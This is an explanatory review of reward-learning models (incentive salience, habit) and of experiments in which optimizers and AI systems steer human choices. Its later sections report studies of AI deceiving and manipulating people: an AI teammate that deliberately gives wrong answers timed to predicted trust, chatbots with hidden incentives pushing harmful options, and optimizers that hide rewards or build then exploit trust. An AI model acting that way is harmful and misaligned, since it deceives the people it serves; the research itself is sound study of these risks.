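Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned wanting into an equation. They keep the learned value *V* from temporal-difference learning and add a factor *κ* (kappa) that acts on it at the moment a cue appears. For a cue that comes just before its reward, the wanting *W* takes one of two forms:

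$$W = \kappa V \qquad\text{or}\qquad W = V + \log \kappa$$

The factor *κ* is a positive number that depends on the person's current state, such as hunger, intoxication or lasting sensitization. (This is not the same *κ* as in the cocaine model of Dezfouli and colleagues.) When *κ* is 1, wanting equals learned value. Each kind of reward has its own *κ*, so hunger makes the smell of bread more attractive but doesn't do the same for the sound of a slot machine.

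Suppose a phone's buzz has a learned value, *V*, of 1. On an ordinary evening *κ* is 1, so the buzz triggers a wanting of 1. If *κ* rises to 3, the same buzz triggers a wanting of 3, even though the person has learned nothing new about the app and *V* is still 1. In Redish's drug model, by contrast, the stored value has to rise with each dose.

A much smaller *κ* is enough to change behavior. The woman whose feed and new book are both worth 1 reads on half her evenings. Suppose wanting replaces *Q* in the softmax rule, with *β* still at 5. On an evening when a notification arrives and her *κ* for the feed is 1.5, she has a 92% chance of picking the feed.

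When several cues lead up to a reward, *κ* acts only on the reward that comes next:

$$W(s) = \kappa r + \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose one cue predicts a second, which predicts sugar worth 1, and *γ* is 0.9. The first cue has a value of 0.9 and the second a value of 1. If *κ* rises to 3, wanting triples for the second cue but stays at 0.9 for the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction in rats. To sensitize some of the rats, they gave them repeated large doses of amphetamine after training, then none for a month. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a brain area that passes on reward signals. Normally its neurons responded most to the first cue, the earliest sign that sugar was coming. In sensitized rats, and in rats with amphetamine in their blood, the response shifted toward the second cue from its first presentations. The response to the sugar did not change. Zhang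 and colleagues acknowledge that this supports their model only if the first cue carries the most information and the second triggers the most wanting.

In related experiments, rats pressed a lever harder for sugar after an injection of amphetamine into the brain, but only during the 30 seconds or so when a sugar cue was present.

### The salt experiments

Multiplying by *κ* can make a cue more or less attractive, but it cannot turn an aversion into an attraction. Zhang and colleagues model such reversals with the second form of their equation, which adds log *κ* to the learned value. In their simulation, a cue for something unpleasant has a learned value close to −1.3. A *κ* of 5 adds 1.6, raising the value to about 0.3.

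*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), by Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson, who helped found the theory) and Berridge, is the clearest demonstration that such reversals occur. They taught rats that a metal lever emerging from the wall signaled a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

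One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a shortage of salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the lever without salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behavior toward a lever that signaled sugar and another that signaled nothing did not change. A few days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

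A learner that relies only on stored values could not behave this way. If the lever's value was −1 the day before, it stays at −1 until the rat tastes the salt again. If the salt is now worth 1 and *α* is 0.1, the lever's value would turn positive after the seventh taste, but the rats approached the lever before they had tasted the salt again.

The result does not rule out reinforcement learning in general. A rat might plan ahead, reasoning from the lever to the salt to what its body needs. Zhang and colleagues concede this, but they find it odd that a plan would vanish whenever the cue does. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a term for how far the body is from its normal balance. *Reward Bases* describes a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by the body's current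 state. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that a food cue triggered less dopamine release soon after rats had eaten their fill, without any new pairing of cue and food. In each of the competing models, a person's state can change the pull of a cue before any new learning.

The salt experiment also does not separate wanting from liking, because a salt shortage raises both. More than 80% of the rats made "liking" faces toward the end of the lever's appearance. The amphetamine experiments separate the two better, because the drug raised wanting for sugar without raising liking.

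Terry Robinson and Berridge say that stress is one of the states that can intensify wanting, and an app can reach its users when they are stressed. An optimizer that decides when to send notifications could come to send more of them at those moments because people respond more often then.

### Habit and the devaluation test

In habit theory, people at first do something because they want the outcome they expect from it. After enough repetition, the context triggers the action directly. Terry Robinson and Berridge recount an old story about a man who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a great way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that the man was smoking. He was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had done it without noticing.

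Frequent use alone doesn't prove a habit, since someone might open an app fifty times a day and enjoy it every time. The standard test is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the action persists. In the animal version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then make the food repulsive by pairing it with illness, or let the rat eat until it is full, and give it the lever again. Pressing now delivers nothing, because a rat that received the food during the test could learn from the bad experience, which would weaken even a habit. A rat that presses less from the start must be acting on what it expects, while one that keeps pressing counts as having a habit.

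Long training has produced habits in some rat studies, but researchers have struggled to show the same in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known attempt, by Tricomi and colleagues. Volunteers practiced pressing keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies failed to replicate this. Two of those teams suggested that people had already formed habits on the first day, so more practice added little.

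Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of the supposedly habitual volunteers still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money in place of food. After training, one of the two outcomes began to cost the students money. The length of training had no significant effect on how much they cut back on pressing for that outcome. In an analysis that sorted the students by behavior, 40 of the 52 with three days of training clearly responded to the change, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day, which is the reverse of what habit theory predicts. The students who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the new rules.

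Other methods have not settled the matter. The main alternative is to reverse the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Some experiments have revealed habits by forcing people to respond quickly, which may leave them no time to override the habit. But *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared two such tests and got different results.

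The training may have been too short. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that a measurable habit might take weeks or months to form. In its experiments, repetition made responses feel more automatic, and that feeling was associated with more slips, but repetition did not make participants less sensitive to changes in value. Someone who has opened the same app every day for years has had far more practice than any of these volunteers. The failures to produce habits in the laboratory are therefore weak evidence against phone habits, though nobody has demonstrated such habits with the standard test.

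Habit looks less convincing as an explanation of addiction. Hogarth reports that smokers choose tobacco less often in the devaluation test after they have smoked as much as they want, so they are acting on its current value. Most human studies have not found that drug users are more prone to habits than other people. According to *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards*, four studies tested whether more dependent users are less sensitive to a drop in the drug's value, and none found that they are. However, *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* lists studies that found weaker goal-directed control in people with alcohol use disorder, binge eating disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, often in proportion to severity.

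There is less evidence on gambling. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (van Timmeren and Clark, 2026) found no study that had used the devaluation test on people with gambling disorder. Six studies used an indirect test, which measures whether people plan ahead or just repeat recently rewarded choices. In three of them, people with gambling problems planned less than others. But in the two studies that compared a casino with a café, real or virtual, gamblers planned more in the casino, the opposite of what habit theory would suggest.

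Terry Robinson and Berridge add that people with addictions have to be inventive to find money and dealers, which they could not do by following a fixed routine. *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* gives a partial answer from habit theorists. It describes a brain system that switches control between planning and habit, so someone could plan a purchase carefully and then smoke without thinking. Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Bad habits–good goals?*, go further and place every response on a continuum between the two.

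### Where the three accounts differ

The theories make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change. The first column of predictions is for ordinary rewards, without Redish's drug term.

| What changes | Prediction errors alone | Incentive sensitization | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards stop | Use declines as each empty visit lowers the learned value. | Use declines more slowly, because *κ* amplifies the value that remains. | The action continues at first in its usual context, then weakens as it goes unrewarded. |
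| Pleasure fades | The learned value falls to match the smaller reward. | Wanting can hold steady or grow if *κ* rises. | The action continues until repeated disappointment weakens it. |
| A cue returns after abstinence | The cue has the value it had when the person stopped. | The cue can trigger wanting as strong as before or stronger, especially under stress. | The old context triggers the action, with or without craving. |

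If an app with a learned value of 1 stops giving any reward, its learned value falls to 0.35 after ten visits when *α* is 0.1. If *κ* is 3, the app's cue still triggers a wanting of 1.05, slightly more than an unsensitized person felt at the start. If the app's rewards only halve, the value settles at 0.5, and a *κ* of 2 is enough to keep wanting at 1.

In the multiplied form, though, wanting must eventually disappear if the reward does, because any multiple of zero is zero. The model needs the added form to explain wanting something that gives no pleasure. In an extreme case, researchers stimulated a rat's amygdala each time it came near a rod that gave painful shocks, and the rat kept returning to touch the rod and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

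Abstinence gives the clearest evidence for sensitization over stored values. Craving for a drug can be stronger after a month without it than in the first few days, but a stored value should not grow while a person has no contact with the drug. Terry Robinson and Berridge suggest that tolerance from heavy use hides the sensitization at first and then wears off. Blocking the usual action helps to tell wanting from habit. Someone who moves an app's icon and then taps the empty spot has probably acted out of habit. If they then search for the app, they want something from it.

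### What clicks, visits and ratings measure

*Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches each process to its own measures. For example, craving and approach behavior indicate wanting, and devaluation tests indicate habit. An optimizer, by contrast, has only the signals its product happens to record.

Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, provide some evidence on what those signals reflect. They had 411 young adults press keys that made app logos grow or shrink, as if moving closer or farther away, and used response speed to measure automatic wanting. Social network logos drew a stronger approach response than those of apps such as Maps and Weather. People with a stronger response checked social media more often, but their use was not more problematic. Both checking frequency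 and problematic use also varied with people's reported urges. The study relied partly on self-reports from a single occasion, so it cannot establish causation. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* found that time spent and checking frequency are associated with distinctly different motives, so an optimizer trained on one may favor different things from an optimizer trained on the other.

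The table extends these findings to the signals optimizers commonly use. Much of the table is inference, since few studies have compared the signals directly.

| Response signal | What it mostly reflects | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a notification | Wanting | A message that needs an answer |
| Return visit | Wanting and habit | A practical need, such as work |
| Viewing time | A mixture of wanting, liking and habit | Difficulty stopping, or a video left running |
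| Thumbs-up or heart | Liking, or a judgment of quality | Politeness, as with the hearts that ended chats |
| Rating after a session | Liking, as the person remembers it | A wish to finish the survey |
| Later answer about whether the time was well spent | Endorsed value | A wish to seem sensible |

Ratings come closer to liking than clicks do, but they don't measure pleasure alone. Zou and colleagues distinguish the pleasure of a reward from a person's broader evaluation of the outcome. A user may give a chatbot a thumbs-up because the answer was correct, even if they didn't enjoy reading it.

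The choice of signal matters most when wanting and liking move in opposite directions. Suppose a company tests two versions of an app. Sessions in version A are worth 0.8, and its cues leave *κ* at 1. Sessions in version B are worth 0.6, but its unpredictable notifications raise *κ* to 2. Users have learned these session values, and their alternative is worth 1. With *β* at 5, users respond to 27% of cues from version A and 73% of cues from version B. The company will release version B if it selects for return visits and version A if it selects for ratings after each session.

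Training on return visits would have the same effect as this selection. The size of the effect depends on how much a product can raise *κ*. To estimate this, researchers must measure wanting and liking separately, as one trial with chatbot users did.

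## Experiments in which an optimizer shapes human choices

A model of how people learn predicts what someone will do after a given sequence of rewards. An optimizer can use the model in reverse to find the sequence that will produce a target behavior. This is hard to detect in a live app, where clips also attract people by being good. Several groups have therefore tried it in experiments, where they can fix how many rewards each option carries and let the optimizer control only the timing.

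### Training on a model of the learner

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, give a general method. (Amir Dezfouli also led the work on the cocaine model with a shifting baseline.) They begin with records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fit a recurrent neural network to them, a kind of network that carries a memory of earlier inputs forward. After each trial the network takes in the person's last action, the reward and whatever was on the screen. It updates its internal state and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the network's parameters Θ to minimize

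$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^{n}_{t}(a^{n}_{t})$$

where *π* is the probability the network gave to the action *a* that person *n* actually took on trial *t*. The network has no built-in learning rate or prediction error. It can pick up any regularity in the records, such as a tendency to alternate between options. It can also be tiny, and Dezfouli and colleagues needed only ten units to model people in their main task.

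They then freeze this network and use reinforcement learning to train a second one to steer it. On each trial, this optimizer reads the simulated person's internal state, which summarizes everything that has happened so far, and chooses which rewards to offer next. It earns a reward whenever the simulated person does what the experimenters want. In the main task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained 18 versions of the optimizer for up to 900,000 steps each and tested them in 2,000 simulated sessions at a time, more than anyone could run with real people.

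Finally, the optimizer interacts with new people. The fitted network no longer makes choices and only tracks the real person's, so that the optimizer can use it to estimate the person's current state. The optimizer has finished training by this point, so it reacts to each person without learning from them, while the person is still learning. These experiments therefore differ from a deployed feed, which retrains on its users, and from games in which both sides keep adapting.

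### Hiding one option's rewards

In the main task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the optimizer set whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. Its goal was to make people pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make the target pay every time.

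Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the optimizer on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an even split. Simulated people chose it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because the people tested differed from those in the original data.

A reward counted toward the 25 even if nobody collected it, and people saw only the outcome of the square they picked. The optimizer exploited this by placing the other square's rewards on trials when the person was very likely to pick the target. In simulations, it typically opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person was consistently choosing the target, the optimizer began using up the other square's rewards unseen. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for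 later with little downside. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. For them, the optimizer put a reward on the other square just as they switched back.

The tactic depends on predicting when a person is likely to choose each square. Suppose a woman has a 95% chance of picking the target on half of the trials and a 45% chance on the rest, so she picks it 70 times. If the optimizer places all 50 rewards on the 95% trials, she will find about 24 of the target's rewards and about one of the other square's. The target will then seem to give a reward 34% of the time and the other square 4%. If she had the same 70% chance on every trial, the timing of the rewards would make no difference, and both squares would seem to give a reward 25% of the time.

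Her preference for the target is reasonable given what she has seen, because she never learns what the other square would have paid. It also costs her very little, since she ends up with about 25 cents, the same as if she had flipped a coin for every choice.

The optimizer set the rewards of both options, which most apps cannot do. A video app controls every option in its own feed, but it cannot make a book dull on the evenings someone chooses to read.

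### Errors and trust

The method also works without control over rewards. In a second task, people saw a shape on each of 350 trials and had to press the space bar for one shape, which appeared 90% of the time, but not for the other. The optimizer was set up to cause mistakes by controlling only the order of the shapes. It had no information about how a particular person was responding.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested 139 people on the optimizer's order. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the random order. The optimizer had moved more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but kept them far enough apart that people wouldn't become alert. The analysis excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly careful participants.

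The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any part of them to a trustee, played by the optimizer. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments and had generally invested more after a generous one.

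They then trained two optimizers on this model. The first was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid large shares in the early rounds, up to 75% if the investor had sent very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

The other optimizer tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the investor sends *x* units, the repayment *y* that would leave both with the same amount from that round satisfies

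$$20 - x + y = 3x - y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = 2x - 10$$

An investor who sends 10 units should get back 10 of the 30, leaving both players with 20. If the investor sends less than 5, no repayment can equalize the round, because the investor has already kept more than the trustee can end up with. The optimizer therefore began with large repayments to encourage bigger investments, which it could later divide evenly. In a test with 155 people, it left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish optimizer. Both optimizers built trust early, and whether they later exploited it depended only on their objective.

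### The choice engineering competition

Dezfouli and colleagues took the two-square task from a public contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit reward schedules that would push people toward one of two options. The contest had the same rules, with 100 choices and exactly 25 rewards on each side. Entrants could use a quantitative model of choice, which Dan and Loewenstein call choice engineering, or psychological principles and intuition, which economists call choice architecture.

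The contest had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules. In the dynamic track, a program chose the next rewards based on the person's earlier choices. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online and assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winner used a model called CATIE, short for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. A CATIE learner averages past rewards, follows trends, tends to repeat its last choice and sometimes explores. The university reports that the winner's schedule significantly outperformed those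 built on Q-learning, the standard updating rule for *Q*, and those built on intuition.

That ranking holds only for the static track. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a program that used no quantitative model and achieved the best result in either track. The 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time. Its two slightly different versions beat the best static schedule by about 5 percentage points, so people facing that schedule chose the target roughly 65% of the time.

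*Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, reports that even in the static track, the team's best intuitive schedule reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. The schedule placed the target's rewards early and the other side's rewards at the end or right after a reward on the target, when people were unlikely to switch. CATIE may have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group without clearly beating the best of them.

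The winning program's name, RaCaS, stands for "regularity as carrot and stick". Colleagues who tried out early schedules kept remarking that they had figured out the logic, so the designers decided to give people a pattern to figure out. The program at first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and toward the end it made rewards more frequent again. If someone tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target and stayed. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row on the target, the program went back to an easier pattern. It placed rewards on the other side only when the target also had one or in the last trials.

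Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people value regularity for its own sake, so models that include only reward are incomplete. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the program works. RaCaS also hid the other side's rewards, and on average about three quarters of the rewards people found came from the target, so an ordinary reward learner would come to prefer the target too. To isolate the effect of regularity, they would have to compare RaCaS with a program that hides the other side's rewards equally well but rewards choices of the target irregularly. They acknowledge that their study can't separate predictability from a sense of control or a dislike of risk. A preference for regularity would also be hard to reconcile with the rats that preferred a cue that brought food only half the time.

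As in the simpler calculation above, people under RaCaS earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. The difference was worth about three cents, so people had little reason to try the other side more.

### How good the model has to be

Dezfouli and colleagues also tried optimizers on learners they were not designed for, as did Dan and Loewenstein. Every row of the table except the first shows results from simulations.

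| Schedule designed for | Learner it faced | Adapts to choices? | Share choosing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Real people | Yes | 70% |
| People (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Q-learner | Yes | 55.2% |
| Q-learner (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Q-learner | Yes | 73.4% |
| Q-learner (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Network fitted to people | Yes | 58.1% |
| Q-learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Q-learner | Yes | 70% |
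| CATIE learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Q-learner | Yes | 52% |
| Q-learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Q-learner | No | 64% |
| CATIE learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Q-learner | No | 53% |
| No model, target's rewards first | Q-learner | No | 55% |

An optimizer with the wrong model of the learner loses most of its effect, and can do worse than a schedule that simply puts the target's rewards first. Observing the learner's choices did not solve this problem, since the adaptive schedule for a CATIE learner got only 52% from a Q-learner. The table is also evidence against Q-learning as a full account of how people choose, because a schedule that works well on a Q-learner works much less well on a network fitted to people's choices.

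But a model doesn't have to be mathematical to be good enough. RaCaS and the trained network both got people to choose the target about 70% of the time, under nearly the same rules and with the same pay. This nearly replicates the result with a different method, though the two programs never competed directly. RaCaS combined its designers' correct hunch about people with the ability to respond to each person, and that apparently worked about as well as a network fitted to hundreds of players.

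More data should allow better models. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* used 617,871 choices by 862 people, and its neural networks and hybrid models captured patterns that basic reinforcement-learning models missed. It credits this partly to the dataset's size. Kuaishou's recommender could collect as many choices in minutes, although its logs are much messier than experimental data.

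*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of human trust in a setting closer to ordinary work. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI teammate and decided how much weight to give each member's answer. After ten normal rounds, the AI began to give some wrong answers on purpose, choosing when to do so by predicting how much the team would trust it. When it predicted trust with a neural network, it significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams. When it used a psychological model that mostly counts right and wrong answers, the drop for 12 other teams was not significant. The two versions also planned differently, so the trust models may not fully explain the difference in results. The teams learned to distrust the AI, but only after they had lost points. They saw the correct answer after every round, feedback that people who follow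 an AI's advice often don't get.

### Steering a group toward a shared benefit

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, used the method for a purpose the participants would probably endorse. Groups of four drew on a common pool of 200 units. In each round a manager allocated units to the players, who could keep them or put some back. Whatever they put back grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit, and the game ended early if the pool ran out. The researchers built networks that imitated human players, trained a manager on them to maximize what players kept over the whole game, and then tested it on new groups of people.

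Giving players equal shares usually emptied the pool. When shares were proportional to each player's last contribution, the pool lasted to the end in 60% of games, but never with all four players still active, because a player who once contributed nothing received nothing from then on. The trained manager gave such players nothing for only a few rounds, then made them a generous offer. Players earned about 150% more under the trained manager than under the best simple rule. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of its games, and all four players were still active in over half of those.

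Dezfouli and colleagues point out that, in their own method, a network fitted to ordinary behavior may predict badly once an optimizer pushes people into unfamiliar situations. Koster and colleagues addressed this problem by adding the new games to their data, building new imitations of players and training a second manager. When groups played three games in a row with this manager, their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. The manager's influence did not wear off as people got used to it, at least within one session.

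After studying what the first manager did, the team wrote a simple rule that copied its main strategy of sharing more equally when the pool was nearly full. The rule did about as well as the first manager and slightly worse than the second. Players preferred the rule to both managers and judged it fairer and easier to understand.

### Language models with hidden aims

These optimizers all chose among a few rewards, shapes, answers or allocations. A chatbot can choose its words, and it has learned something about people from its training text, so experimenters can give it an aim without first fitting a model of its users. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with a chatbot that was either neutral or had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people shifted toward the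 harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-incentive chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one. The rate was about the same (41.5%) when the hidden-incentive chatbot was also given a set of psychological strategies.

These chatbots followed instructions and did not learn from a response signal, so the experiment shows that such influence is possible but does not show that training would produce it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends the approach to nine experiments with 10,101 people. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behavior. This separation is sensible if extra tactics can add as little influence as they did in the 2025 experiment.

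### After the session ends

None of the experiments with reward schedules measured whether people valued anything differently afterward. In the task with two squares, participants wanted money before and after, and the optimizer changed only which square they expected to earn them money. This change in learned value could vanish as soon as someone explained the trick. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* comes closer to measuring values because it asked people to rate the options. But *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a warning display for manipulative chatbots, describes the belief changes found with hidden-incentive agents as short term.

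The standard learning model gives some reason to expect a false impression to outlast its cause. The woman who came to expect 0.34 from the target and 0.04 from the other square would be slow to adjust if both squares began to pay at random a quarter of the time. With *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 5, she would pick the target 82% of the time at first and still about 67% of the time after 20 more choices. She would correct her estimate of the other square slowly because she would rarely try it. If she could see what both squares paid on every trial, she would pick the target about 55% of the time after those 20 choices.

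Researchers could test this by inviting participants back a week later to choose again without the optimizer. They could also tell half the participants that the two squares had carried equal rewards, to see whether any remaining preference depends on a mistaken belief.

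## What happens when both sides keep learning

Unlike the optimizers in those experiments, a deployed feed keeps learning from its users while they learn from it. A person's values can shift in this loop even if the optimizer does no planning.

### Drift without a plan

Suppose a feed carries clips about cooking and chess, and a clip on either topic is worth 1 to a new user. She doesn't know that yet. Her learned value is 0.2 for cooking and 0.1 for chess, perhaps because a friend once sent her a good recipe. The feed estimates these values from her behavior and always shows the topic with the higher one. With *α* at 0.1, her value for cooking after *n* clips is

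$$V_n = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

which comes to 0.90 after 20 clips. Her value for chess is still 0.1, because she has seen none. Given a choice between the two, with *β* at 5, she now picks cooking 98% of the time, up from 62% at the start. If the feed had alternated the topics over those 20 clips, she would pick cooking 54% of the time.

The feed only matched her current taste at each step. Her log contains no sign of a mistake, since she enjoyed every clip and the prediction that she prefers cooking has come true. She has lost little here, because chess would have been no better. But if chess were worth 2 to her, she would never find out from this feed.

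Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a stronger kind of drift. They represent a person's tastes *p* and each item *q* as arrows of length 1, and the person's liking for an item as the cosine of the angle between the two. After each item, the tastes turn toward it if the person liked it and away from it if they didn't:

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^{\top} q)\,q$$

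Here *η* measures how impressionable the person is. Each repetition of the same item divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + *η*. With *η* at 0.1, a liking of 0.2 grows to 0.81 after 20 repetitions and to more than 0.99 after 50. A system can therefore maximize ratings by finding one item the person slightly likes and showing it indefinitely.

Dean and Morgenstern call that goal almost trivial and study a harder one, recommending things people like without moving their tastes far from where they began. They prove that a suitable mix of items can do this if the catalog is varied enough and the system knows the person's initial tastes. Their model leaves out boredom, which they acknowledge works in the opposite direction. Unlike the learning rule, it also doesn't let an item's quality limit how much a person can come to like it, so a mediocre clip can become a favorite through repetition alone.

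People might also limit the drift themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models each click as moving a person's opinion to a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommendation. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, someone who starts firmly against a policy, at −1, and clicks on every article in favor of it, at +1, ends up at +0.5. Someone who clicks less whenever the drift exceeds some tolerance can keep it within that tolerance and still enjoy part of the content.

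This remedy works only if opinions return to their starting point when a person stops clicking. Under the learning rule, the cooking fan's value would still be 0.90 after a break. The person must also notice the drift, but the cooking fan has no reason to.

In simulations, whether drift pushes people toward extremes depends on assumptions about how people react. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated users whose opinions, likes and watch times all affected what they saw next. Populations that began neutral were more prone to polarization, while those that began polarized did not become more so. Giving viral content more weight reduced polarization. An earlier model they review, with one user and two opposing articles, produced a spiral in which more extreme opinions led to more clicks, which made opinions more extreme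 still. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite work in which recommendations influenced every individual's opinion but left the distribution across the population unchanged, so a survey of overall opinion could miss the effect.

### The faster side can be the follower

None of these feeds accounts in advance for how a person will respond to it. Game theorists study this kind of anticipation by asking which side commits first. The *leader* commits to a strategy, and the *follower* observes it and chooses the best reply. If both choose as well as possible, the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

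*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that when two sides keep adapting to each other, the slower side leads. People who change their habits over weeks therefore lead a feed that updates within minutes. Between two moves by the slower side, the faster side has time to settle on its best reply, so the slower side can lead by choosing its move with that reply in mind. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past that filter. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they do better to write emails that will get past the filter after it has reacted.

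Neither role is always better. In one example Zrnic and colleagues analyze, a model predicts an outcome from measured features that the people it scores can inflate. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from a single feature whose true weight is 1, and applicants can inflate it by up to 2. If applicants inflate it by *m*, the lender's best weight is 1/(1 + *m*²), so their scores rise by *m*/(1 + *m*²).

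| | Lender leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation *m* | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the lender uses | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in applicants' scores | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lender's avoidable error | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the lender leads, its weight on the feature is already fixed, so applicants inflate the feature as much as they can. The lender expects this and gives the feature little weight. When the lender adapts faster than the applicants, the applicants lead instead. They stop inflating at 1, because inflating more would make the lender discount the feature so heavily that their scores would fall. Both sides end up better off than when the lender leads.

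The applicants have to act together, though, because the lender's weight depends on their average behavior. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-share drivers who did this by logging off at the same time, waiting for the shortage to raise fares, and then logging back on. A single viewer cannot lead a feed's retraining on pooled data, but she may be able to lead the part that responds to her own history.

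A platform can also choose how often to update, and so which side leads. It can lead and follow at the same time. If its recommendations change within a session but its objective remains viewing time for years, users can lead the recommendations while they follow the objective. But leading benefits only those who anticipate how the other side will respond. Someone who judges each clip on its own merits may change slowly but gains nothing from moving first.

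### Knowing how the other side learns

A player can also try to influence what the other side learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters *θ*¹ to do better against the opponent's current parameters *θ*². The method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA, looks one step further ahead and maximizes

$$V^1\big(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2(\theta^1)\big)$$

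where Δ*θ*² is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on what the first player does now, so the first player can choose its behavior partly for the lesson it teaches.

Shaping can benefit both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA learners playing the game repeatedly learn tit for tat, cooperating if the other cooperated in the last round and defecting if it defected. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA learner assumes its opponent is naive and does no shaping of its own. That assumption is wrong when two LOLA learners play each other, though it may be closer to the truth when the opponent is a person watching videos.

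*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) measures how much a planner can gain from a naive player that learns and chooses by the same rules as the woman with the feed and the book. The planner knows those rules, the payoffs and every past action, so it can calculate the naive player's *Q* values exactly and plan how to change them.

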